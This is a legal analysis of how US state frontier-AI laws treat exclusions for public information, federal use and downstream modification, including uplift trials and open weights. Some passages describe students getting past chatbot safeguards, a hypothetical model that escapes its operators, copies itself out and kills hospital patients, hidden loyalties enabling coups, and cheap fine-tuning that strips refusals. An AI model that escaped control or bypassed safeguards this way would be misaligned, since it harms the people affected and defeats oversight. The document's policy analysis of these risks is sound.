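A rough test may still be the practical choice, because comparing a model's answer with a published document is easier than calculating the harm the model adds. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence on biological risk was too limited to support a numerical threshold. If the law required developers to calculate added harm, their estimates would depend largely on guesses.

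### Synthesis, tailoring and speed

Critics of the exclusion can argue that a model's danger rarely depends on secret information, because the model can gather scattered public facts, fit them to one person's situation and do in minutes what would take that person weeks.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made much the same point when it contrasted frontier models with search engines. In the same analysis, it cited an MIT classroom exercise in which students used chatbots to see whether untrained people could get help with dangerous pathogens. Within an hour, the students had got around the chatbots' safeguards, identified four potential pandemic pathogens and obtained detailed guidance. The committee did not mention a comparison group using only a search engine, so the exercise is weak evidence of how much the chatbots added.

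Anthropic's tests better support the critics. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model "reliably recombined and extended published knowledge" but rarely produced approaches that reviewers considered new. If all recombined knowledge counted as public, the exclusion would cover most of what such a model contributes to weapons risk.

The reply is that the words "substantially similar form" already limit the exclusion to repetition. A plan that draws on twenty papers is not in the form of any of them, and advice about one user's failed experiment is not in the form of a general guide, so on this view harm from either would still fall within the definition.

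The scale that Anthropic used in April 2026 to rate help from its Claude Mythos Preview model shows where the exclusion might end. Level 0 help adds nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Level 1 is a basic synthesis of the published record, and level 2 is specific help that saves an expert meaningful time. Level 3 is comparable to consulting a specialist, and level 4 to consulting a world-leading expert. Level 0 fits the exclusion well. If the reply about form is right, help from level 1 upward can fall outside the exclusion, although only the higher levels look like the "expert-level assistance" that the definition requires. The median expert on Anthropic's panel rated the model at level 2.

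The reply is convincing for synthesis and fairly convincing for tailoring, but it fails for speed. A complete procedure might sit in a badly indexed archive where a determined person would need a month to find it, while a model could produce the same text in ten seconds. The exclusion would apply because the form is identical, even though the model saved the attacker a month and perhaps kept him from giving up. SB 1047's test handled this case better, because a court could have asked whether an ordinary person would reasonably have found the archive.

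### What models add to a search engine

Researchers have tried to measure how much a model helps someone who already has internet access. In an "uplift" trial, one group gets AI models and the internet, and a control group gets only the internet. This is close to the comparison in SB 53 if the control group has no access to foundation models.

The largest laboratory trial found no clear difference between novices who had access to chatbots and those who did not (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. They blocked the control group's access to chatbots and gave the other group leading models with their safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on five tasks modelled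 on laboratory work with viruses.

Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, against 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight disadvantage and a large benefit. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

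*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result for work done on a computer. The study gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked either only with models or only without them. People working without models had to use Google's plain web results so that they would not see its AI-written overviews.

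Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the problem sets also had scores from experts who had used the internet but no models, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting everything they could from the models.

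By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory work. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation that took part in the laboratory trial, had wanted to test this. The contrast between the trials suggests that in 2025 models were much better than search engines at supplying answers, but that answers alone were not enough for most novices to complete the work.

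Both trials used models that are now more than a year old. The best evidence on newer models comes from developers' own trials, which are much smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists only one such trial, by Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the control group had only basic internet resources.

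Anthropic ran a more informative trial for its April 2026 assessment. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a detailed laboratory procedure for a difficult virology task. Six had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Claude Mythos Preview. Graders checked each procedure for 18 errors, any of which would make it fail. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 errors, compared with 6.6 for the Opus group, and wrote significantly better procedures than the internet-only group, but nobody in any group produced a complete procedure.

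The procedure in that trial was already "known and published", yet trained biologists with a model did better than trained biologists who could only search for the information. If a model's answer closely followed the published procedure, a developer could say that the exclusion applied, despite evidence from its own trial that the model helped.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported a chemistry trial of Mythos 5 in which seven PhD chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic found that the model gave significant help compared with the internet alone. In another exercise, six biologists each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on a plan to protect crops from a disease. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but the exercise had no internet-only group to test that estimate.

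Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 can significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, and decided to treat the model as if it can. The samples are too small to show how large the effect is, and Anthropic has an interest in the results of tests on its own product. But this finding goes against its commercial interest and is consistent with the larger study by Zhang and colleagues.

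A developer of a current model would therefore find it hard to argue that the model provides nothing beyond what a search engine does. The developer could more plausibly argue that particular answers match particular public documents, which is the comparison SB 53 requires.

### Who has to prove it, and as of what date?

The statutes do not assign the burden of proof, and there are reasonable arguments for placing it on either side. The exclusion is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that the attorney general must prove that the information was not public. That would require ruling out every public source. But courts often expect the party that relies on an exception to prove it, and the developer is better placed to do so because it knows what its model produced and needs to find only one matching source.

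Most cases will never go beyond the developer's own risk assessment, where it first decides whether an exclusion applies. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a public framework for SB 53 that describes how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks. If a company decides that an exclusion applies, outsiders may see only a summary of the assessment, or nothing about the excluded risk at all. A company also has good reason to withhold its evidence, because a list of public documents that match its model's most dangerous answers would help attackers find that information. SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect public safety.

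The record-keeping rules do not solve this problem. According to AGORA's copy of SB 1047, the bill would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests, including the results, for as long as a model was available plus five years. SB 53 requires a developer to keep for five years whatever it redacts from a published document, but does not specifically require it to record which public sources it relied on. A careful company would keep a dated record of those sources anyway, to support a good-faith defence of its public statements.

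The acts do not specify a date for the comparison either. SB 53's exclusion is in the present tense (information that "is" publicly accessible), so the most natural date depends on the duty in question. Under the text of the act in AGORA, a large developer's summaries of its risk assessments are due by the time it deploys a new model, so the developer has to look at what is public then. If someone posts the information online six months later, the original assessment was still required, but the developer can leave the risk out of later assessments, such as the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. Conversely, if the only public source disappears, a risk that the developer had properly excluded may become a catastrophic risk.

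For incident reports, it is harder to choose the date on which to test whether information was public. Suppose an attacker gets help from a model in February, a journal publishes the same information in March, and the attack kills 60 people in June. If the test uses the June date, the information was already public, and the developer could argue that it has nothing to report. February is the better date because the attacker got the information then and could not have found it elsewhere. Otherwise, a publication that played no part in the attack would cancel the developer's duty to report it.

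## Which government uses of AI are exempt?

The exclusion for government activity covers "lawful activity of the federal government", and none of the three states added an explanation. It narrows what a developer must assess and report, but it gives federal agencies no new powers, and the acts still apply to a company whose largest customer is the government.

### What the exclusion removes

A developer that supplies a model to a federal agency normally "deploys" it, because the agency is a third party. Without the exclusion, the developer would have to consider every listed catastrophe that the agency's use might foreseeably cause.

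Much lawful military violence would fall outside the definition even without the exclusion. A killing by an unsupervised model counts only if it would be murder had a human done it, and a soldier who lawfully kills an enemy fighter does not commit murder. The exclusion matters more for cyberattacks, which count whether or not they are crimes. If a military command sent an unsupervised model to attack an enemy's power grid and caused $3 billion in damage, the operation would fit the main definition, and only the exclusion would exempt it. Anthropic's usage policy for the defence department already allowed offensive cyber operations as of January 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

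For a model on general sale, the exclusion saves the developer little work, because the developer must still find out whether criminals could use the model for the same attack, and the tests are largely the same. The exclusion matters more for models that only the government uses, such as Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security users. Even then, the developer must assess risks that don't come from the agency's activity, such as theft of the weights from the developer's servers. It must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, although it may redact information where national security requires it.

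### How far a state can regulate federal operations

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law override conflicting state law. The Supreme Court developed from it the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, which stops states from controlling or penalising the federal government's work. The Court held in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) that Maryland could not tax the Bank of the United States, and in *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920) that a state could not punish a postal employee for driving a government truck without a state licence. *Hancock v. Train* (1976) applied the same principle to hold that Kentucky could not make federal installations obtain air pollution permits, because Congress had not clearly allowed it.

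Those cases protect the government itself, but companies that sell to it get much less protection. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the state required out-of-state liquor suppliers to report their shipments to military bases and label the bottles. The federal government objected that the rules raised its costs, but the Court upheld them. The lead opinion reasoned that a state rule is invalid if it regulates the United States directly or discriminates against the government or the people it deals with.

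In *United States v. Washington* (2022), a unanimous Court applied the ban on discrimination to strike down a workers' compensation law that made claims easier only for people working for federal contractors at a nuclear site. A state also cannot override a federal agency's choice of supplier. In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), the Court held that Arkansas could not require a state licence from a contractor building an air force base, because federal officials had already judged the company fit for the job.

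The three AI acts regulate private developers, treat federal customers no worse than others, and mostly require companies to write, publish and report information. They look more like North Dakota's reporting rule than Arkansas's licensing requirement, so most of their duties would probably have survived a challenge even without a federal exclusion. A requirement to reveal classified operations would not have survived, but federal secrecy law would override it anyway.

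The exclusion therefore gives the federal government more room than the Constitution requires. It has practical reasons behind it, since it keeps state lawyers out of military planning and spares developers from having to describe operations they may know nothing about. The California Legislature left no clear explanation of its own. Newsom had rejected the view that California has no role in regulating AI's national security implications, in a veto message that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted.

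The constitutional reason also explains why the exclusion covers only the federal government. A state can regulate its own agencies, cities and police, so it doesn't need to exempt them. For example, a National Guard unit belongs to the state while under a governor's command and to the federal government once called into federal service, so the exclusion would cover its lawful use of a model only during federal service.

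The exemption leaves out foreign governments, which have no claim under the Supremacy Clause and some of which are the attackers lawmakers worry about. But it also leaves out allies. If a British agency used an American model for an unsupervised cyber operation that was lawful in Britain, the developer would still have to count the risk. Some duties of this kind could face a constitutional objection. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with the president's foreign policy. A general duty to assess a model's dangers is much less likely to interfere in that way.

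### SB 1047's narrower rule

The final text of SB 1047 in AGORA exempted developers from the bill's main safety duties only "to the extent that the requirements would strictly conflict" with a contract between the developer and a federal entity. The bill used this narrower rule instead of an exclusion for federal activity. The duties still applied to every use outside such a contract, even if the government had already used the same model.

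Suppose a contract barred a developer from disclosing how a classified version of its model performed in tests. Under SB 1047, the developer would not have had to publish those results, but it would still have had to run the tests and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. A contract that didn't mention testing or disclosure would not have changed the developer's duties. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from an agency's lawful activity regardless of the contract's terms, even if the agency would have let the developer assess that risk.

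SB 1047's approach also had a weakness, because a federal agency could have cancelled a state safety duty by writing a contradictory term into the contract. SB 53 has the same weakness because it gives way to conflicting federal contracts. California developers therefore benefit from both this rule and the exclusion, while those in New York and Illinois have only the exclusion and the general supremacy of federal law.

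SB 1047 would have raised the harder constitutional question, because it would have barred developers from releasing unreasonably dangerous models. That ban would have looked much like the Arkansas licence if it had been applied to a model the Pentagon had chosen to buy. Yet the legislature put the broader federal exclusion in the other bill, where it was less necessary.

### Agencies, contractors and suppliers

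Private companies do much of the federal government's work, and the exclusion does not mention them. A company that runs a weapons laboratory under contract could argue that its work is effectively federal activity. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), a tax case about contractors that managed federal atomic laboratories. It held that a contractor shares the government's tax immunity only if the two "cannot realistically be viewed as separate entities", so the laboratory contractors had to pay the tax.

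A court could borrow that test and deny the exclusion to nearly all contractors. But the tax case concerned who owed the money, while the exclusion concerns the activity that creates a risk. If a general orders a cyber operation and a contractor's employee types the commands, it is natural to call the operation the government's. That description doesn't fit if the contractor chooses the target itself or uses the same model to run its own payroll. The most sensible reading therefore depends on who made the decision that created the risk.

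The same reading applies to the developer. Selling a model to an agency and training it badly are both the developer's activities. The exclusion covers what the agency lawfully does with the model afterwards. It should not cover a fault that the developer introduced and the agency didn't know about, though the text could be read otherwise.

### Who decides what is lawful?

None of the acts specifies who decides whether a federal activity is lawful. In practice the developer decides first, when it chooses which risks to assess. It cannot know in advance what an agency will do, so it would have to divide the foreseeable uses into lawful and unlawful ones and keep the unlawful ones in its assessment. A risk that officials will use a model in breach of federal law is still a catastrophic risk if it meets the rest of the definition.

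A court might rule on the activity years later, or never if the programme stays secret. If the court finds the activity unlawful, the exclusion did not apply, and the developer's original assessment left out something it should have included. The good-faith defence could still protect the developer's public statements.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, centered on a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept the term and drop its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

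Anthropic argued that Claude could not reliably carry out autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". It did not argue that the two uses were always illegal. An agency might, for instance, lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people, and a model could turn them into a detailed profile of each person without any official breaking a rule that legislators wrote with human clerks in mind.

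Anthropic refused the department's final demand on 26 February. President Donald Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two different statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising it, and that the designation was also unlawful under the procurement statute before her.

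Four weeks later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department acted because Anthropic refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because of its views on AI policy (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s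 Case Next?*, 2026).

The case did not involve SB 53, but it shows that judges with months to study a federal action can disagree about whether it was lawful. The two courts applied different procurement statutes, but they reached opposite conclusions on free speech about much the same conduct. A developer's safety staff will find it harder to judge whether a federal action is lawful, because they must do so before it happens.

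The dispute also shows that a developer that has to separate lawful from unlawful federal use will often have only the agency's word to rely on. Lin found that Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions. Asking questions can also create distrust. One of the department's stated reasons for distrusting Anthropic was that an executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation, though Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

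### Two failures during federal use

The text doesn't settle what happens when lawful use goes wrong because the model malfunctions. Two examples show that the answer depends on the kind of failure.

In the first case, the military uses a frontier model to identify targets. The model mistakes a crowded market for an arms depot, and the strike kills 80 people. The deaths exceed the threshold, but the risk probably falls outside the definition even without the exclusion. If an officer meaningfully reviewed the target, the model was not acting without human oversight. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the US military said humans make the final decisions. If nobody reviewed the target, the strike still counts only if it would be murder had a human done it, and an honest mistake about a target usually isn't murder. The model also didn't evade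 anyone's control, because it was doing the job it had been given.

But if commanders knew the model often made this mistake and still let it fire unsupervised, such extreme recklessness could amount to murder. It might also make the strike unlawful, in which case the exclusion would not apply. For killings, the tests for murder and for unlawfulness usually give the same result, so the exclusion rarely decides such a case alone.

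The victims' families would face a separate obstacle if they sued the developer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter crash, the Supreme Court shielded military suppliers from state liability for some design defects. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. The last condition gives a developer a reason to look for faults and disclose them to the military even where a state's AI act does not.

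In the second example, the same model is running on a military network when it stops obeying its operators. It copies itself to outside computers and disables a hospital system, and 60 patients die. The main definition lists evading the control of a developer or user, so it covers this risk unless the exclusion applies.

A developer could argue that the risk came "from" lawful federal activity, since the agency was entitled to run the model and the deaths would not have happened otherwise. The better reading is that the agency's activity ended when it lost control of the model. An agency that is trying to shut a model down is not carrying out the attack, and it would be odd to call the attack "lawful activity" of the government when no official chose it. Anthropic's original request in 2024 supports this reading, because the company wanted protection against liability for authorised uses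 of force. California's instruction to construe its act liberally also supports it. But the drafters could have excluded only the intended effects of federal activity and did not, so the developer's argument could still succeed.

The duty to report the deaths is clearer. The act's text in AGORA lists "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" as one kind of critical safety incident. That entry does not use the term "catastrophic risk", so the federal exclusion does not affect it. A single injury would require a report, even if the model was in lawful federal use.

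The developer must first discover the incident, which is difficult on a network it cannot monitor. A contract or a secrecy law might then forbid it to tell the state. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, so a hospital that was attacked could notify the state, but it might not know which model had attacked it.

### The danger from those who hold power

Some researchers think that governments, or people inside them, could commit the worst misuse of AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could seize power by using AI to do the work of soldiers, police and officials. Would-be dictators have always depended on these people, some of whom can refuse, but with AI there may be nobody left to refuse. The paper describes three ways this could happen: leaders could deploy AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could build hidden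 loyalties into systems that others trust, or a few people could get exclusive access to the most powerful models.

The California legislative committee analysis that recorded the new federal exclusion also quoted a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, warning that people who control powerful systems may use them to "suppress dissent". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the same subject in a January 2026 essay that called for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

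On this view, the government should not be trusted with this exclusion. An outright coup is unlawful, so the risk of one is not excluded. But many steps toward it could be lawful when officials take them, such as buying models without usage restrictions, giving those models military tasks and dismissing the people who used to do them. Leaders who control the government's lawyers also greatly influence what counts as lawful, at least until a court rules.

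Defenders of the exclusion reply that the Constitution gives Congress, the federal courts and voters the job of restraining federal power. They add that a state emergency office has no mandate to supervise the armed forces and would do it badly. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, made a related argument against Anthropic, writing that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on. Europe's main AI rules also exclude military and national security uses.

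The reply is persuasive about who should command the military, but less so about whether existing checks can keep up. Those checks had mixed results in the Anthropic dispute. Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction against the government within about a month, but in April the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation "during an active military conflict". Congress can close gaps in surveillance law, but until it does, an unforeseen use may be lawful simply because nobody has prohibited it. Assessing a risk also differs from commanding an army, since a state could ask a developer what its model would enable a government to do without giving the developer, or itself, a veto.

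Even if the exclusion were repealed, a plainly illegal takeover that relied on surveillance, intimidation and obedient software would not be a catastrophic risk if it killed nobody and destroyed no property. Davidson and colleagues propose other measures, including buying military systems from several suppliers, limiting how many such systems one person can direct, and prohibiting the use of government AI for partisan ends. The federal government would have to impose most of these on itself.

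## Who is answerable when someone else modifies the model or builds on it?

Many people use a frontier model through another company's product. A bank might build a customer service agent on the model, a start-up might retrain it on medical notes, or a volunteer might download the weights and change its behaviour. In such cases, the exclusion for software combinations covers harm that the model causes "in combination with other software", but only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". A developer therefore cannot rely on the exclusion merely because another company wrote the rest of the product.

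### What the software clause adds

The main definition already requires the developer's activity to contribute materially to the harm. If the model didn't contribute materially, the developer's release of it normally didn't either, so the risk falls outside the definition even without the exclusion. Suppose a gang attacks a port with ordinary ransomware, does $2 billion of damage, and uses a frontier model only to translate the ransom note. The main definition wouldn't cover this risk, because the translation made no difference to the damage.

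SB 1047 explains the duplication. In the final text reproduced by AGORA, a copy of a model combined with other software was a "covered model derivative", and the bill counted harm that a derivative caused. If a company put a chatbot into a program for running power stations and the rest of the program failed, the derivative had arguably caused the blackout. The software exclusion prevented that result by making the outcome depend on what the model had added to the other software's abilities. SB 53 kept the exclusion even though it dropped derivatives, so that problem no longer arises.

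The exclusion can still have an effect in rare cases, because the main definition depends on the developer's contribution, while the exclusion depends on the model's. Suppose a developer sells its model in a package with a factory-control program it also made. Hackers exploit a flaw in that program and wreck 300 factories. During the attack, the model, running unsupervised, attacks one server that the hackers have already disabled. The developer contributed by putting the flawed program into the factories, but the exclusion would apply because the model contributed nothing that mattered.

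Because the clause excludes only combinations to which the model did not materially contribute, it implies that combinations to which it did contribute materially still count. The definition of "deploy" supports this reading, since it includes making a model available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software". A developer that releases a model for others to build on has to consider what they might foreseeably build.

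### What counts as a material contribution

None of the acts defines the phrase. The nearest established idea is the "substantial factor" test, which California courts use to decide whether someone's conduct caused an injury. Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a standard jury instruction, defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm. It must be more than "remote or trivial", but it need not be the only cause.

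Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation*, the companion instruction on multiple causes, cites *Uriell v. Regents of University of California* (2015), in which a state appeals court held that negligence can be a legal cause of an injury "even though it operated in combination with other causes". By analogy, a model's contribution to an injury would still count even if a start-up had built the model into carelessly written software.

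The instruction on substantial factors has an optional sentence that could matter more. Conduct is not a substantial factor "if the same harm would have occurred without that conduct". Suppose ten companies have released equally capable models, and an attacker picks one. That model's developer can argue that the attacker would otherwise have used one of the other nine, and if this argument works, it would work for any of the ten companies.

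The acts rule this argument out under the public-information exclusion, but not for material contribution. A court could infer that lawmakers didn't want developers to excuse themselves by pointing to one another. That would be the sensible reading, but the text doesn't require it.

The tort test is only a guide. A jury applies it after an injury has happened, whereas a developer has to judge in advance whether its release "will" contribute to harm by strangers. California's legislature also wrote "materially contribute" instead of the familiar "substantial factor", and a court could interpret the two phrases differently.

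### How SB 1047 divided responsibility

SB 1047 generally kept the original developer responsible for modified copies until someone else had invested enough in changing them. Before release, the developer had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and describe how its tests dealt with later modifications. The bill's definition of a modification included removing safeguards, giving the model new tools and combining it with other software. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm. It had to be able to shut down the copies it controlled, but not copies held by others.

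Responsibility passed to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The result counted as a new covered model, and its maker took on the full duties of a developer. The compute threshold for fine-tuning was 30% of the 10^26 operations that defined a covered model, close to the one-third rule that European guidance later adopted for modifiers.

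Spending is a poor guide to danger, though. A publisher that used 4 × 10^25 operations and $12 million to train a model on contract law would have become a developer, while a hobbyist who removed a model's safeguards for $3,000 would not. That result is defensible if the original developer remains responsible for the hobbyist's version, since that developer has the money and expertise to assess the risk.

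But the bill treated a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the hobbyist's $3,000 version was neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. This looks like a drafting mistake. It left the bill without a clear rule for the case that most needed one, although the original developer might still have been responsible because its own model could have "materially enabled" the harm.

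An early draft counted a dangerous capability even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, objected in a coalition letter that this meant counting what a model does once third parties "essentially jailbreak" it. The objection has some merit, because a skilled team with enough data can teach a model many things it could not do before. But a developer that tests only the released version learns little about the modified version a determined attacker would use.

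### New York's clause on intervening people

The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 focused on who inflicted the harm, not on who had altered the model. Under the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor" did not count as the result of a developer's activities unless all of these conditions held:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm;
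- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
- alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* rightly describes this standard as narrower than California's. But it says a developer would be responsible only for harm that could not reasonably have been prevented, when the bill actually made developers responsible for harm they reasonably could have prevented.

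The word "probable" would have caused the most argument. If a million people download a model, it is probable that somebody will remove its safeguards, but not that one of them will kill a hundred people. Whether a person's conduct was probable would have depended on how a court described it. SB 53 requires only a "foreseeable and material risk", so a small chance of a very large disaster can be enough.

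The prevention condition would have been just as hard to apply to a developer that published its weights. If keeping the weights private counts as an "alternative design", nearly every release of weights meets the condition. If it doesn't, the developer can argue that anyone able to retrain the model could have removed any available safeguard.

The clause also covered only harm that a human inflicted. If someone modified a model and the model later did something terrible that nobody had asked for, the clause might not have protected the developer.

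New York repealed the clause in March 2026. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps a weaker provision that was also in the June version. It allows a large frontier developer to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm. The developer can make this argument in court, but the provision does not exempt it from assessing any risk.

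### The exemption that California left out

In September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet asked that a developer's obligations not extend to models "substantially modified by unaffiliated parties". In their letter, printed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they pointed out that downstream companies routinely adapt models in ways that could increase risk, and warned that without a clear line "accountability will be muddled and innovation chilled".

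The argument is reasonable when the modifier adds the danger, because a developer cannot know what a specialist laboratory will teach its model from private data. It is much weaker when the modifier only removes a safeguard, because the model already had the dangerous ability when the developer released it. In the printed passage, the groups asked to relieve the original developer but proposed no duty for the modifier. Under their rule, it might have been nobody's duty to assess the version most likely to cause harm.

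"Substantially modified" would also have needed a definition. SB 53 uses the phrase for a developer's own updated models and lets each large developer explain in its framework how it decides which updates qualify. If the exemption had worked the same way, a company could have written the test for when it was no longer responsible.

None of the three acts contains the exemption or states the opposite, so the original developer's responsibility for foreseeable modifications depends on how they define "deploy" and "catastrophic risk".

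Governor Hochul came closest to addressing the point directly. Her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, stated that a developer reporting an incident with a model "modified by an unaffiliated third party" could describe the limits of its knowledge. This suggests she expected developers to report such incidents. The legislature left the sentence out of the amended act, but New York's new oversight office could use its rulemaking power to restore it. California gave its emergency office no comparable general power, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes.

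### From released weights to a fatal attack

A hypothetical case shows how the duties are divided. Company A, a large frontier developer, publishes the weights of a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Group B, a few volunteers, spends $3,000 on fine-tuning that stops the model from refusing dangerous requests, and posts the result. Company C, a start-up, uses B's version to build an agent that manages computer networks. A customer leaves the agent running unsupervised. It misinterprets a vague instruction, breaks into a chemical plant's control system and causes a gas leak that kills 120 people.

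The risk of such an attack can fit SB 53's definition, which lists unsupervised cyberattacks. The deaths came from one incident, and B's version is most naturally read as still being a frontier model, because the count of computing operations includes the original training run. C's software gave the model its tools, but the model chose the target and wrote the commands. The model therefore contributed materially to the harm, so the software exclusion does not apply. A could not have predicted this particular accident, but it could have foreseen that people would remove the safeguards and build agents.

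A therefore had to consider this kind of risk before publishing the weights, apply its own framework and summarise the assessment in its transparency report. It did not have to prevent the modification.

B and C have no duties under the acts. In California and New York, a "frontier developer" is someone who has trained a frontier model and has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. B used a tiny fraction of that. C trained nothing, and Davis Wright Tremaine reads the New York act as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models.

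The Illinois General Assembly's definition is a little looser. It refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", but doesn't require that the person supplied all of that power. Since those specifications include the original training run, someone could argue that B qualifies. A court would probably resist a reading that treats a few volunteers with $3,000 as frontier developers.

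After the deaths, A must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". It is unclear whether B's version is still one of A's models, and A may not find out that its model was involved. One kind of reportable incident is the "unauthorized" modification of weights that leads to death or injury. That category does not cover B's change if A's licence allowed any modification, but it might if the licence prohibited the removal of safeguards. A stricter licence can therefore give a developer more to report, although these deaths would probably qualify anyway as harm from a catastrophic risk that materialised.

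The table compares the duties in this example under the three acts and the two earlier texts, assuming A is large enough for all five to apply.

| Step | The three state acts | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A publishes the weights | A assesses and discloses foreseeable catastrophic risks | A also takes reasonable care, and may not release the model if the risk is unreasonable | A's safety protocol covers modification, and A may not release the model if the risk is unreasonable |
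| B removes the safeguards | B has no duties | B has no duties, and the status of its version is unclear | B has no duties |
| C builds the agent | C has no duties | C has no duties, but its product may count as a derivative of A's model | C has no duties |
| The agent kills 120 people | A reports if it discovers the incident and the model still counts as its own | A reports within 72 hours | A reports within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the harm no longer counts as A's because people intervened |

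No column lists a duty for B or C. The texts differ mainly in how much they require of A, and only the two earlier ones could have stopped A from publishing the weights. The victims' families could still sue B or C for negligence, but neither is likely to have the money to compensate 120 families.

### The dispute over open weights

A company that keeps its weights private can put filters around its model, watch for misuse, close accounts and fix faults later. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies, and anyone can run the model without the filters or the monitoring. The refusals trained into the model remain at first, but further training can weaken or remove them using far less computing power than the original training.

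The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the same trade-off. An open tool, whose code and parameters are available, is easy to alter and easier for bad actors to misuse than a closed one. But independent experts can also examine it, whereas they have to take a closed tool's developer at its word for much of what the safeguards do.

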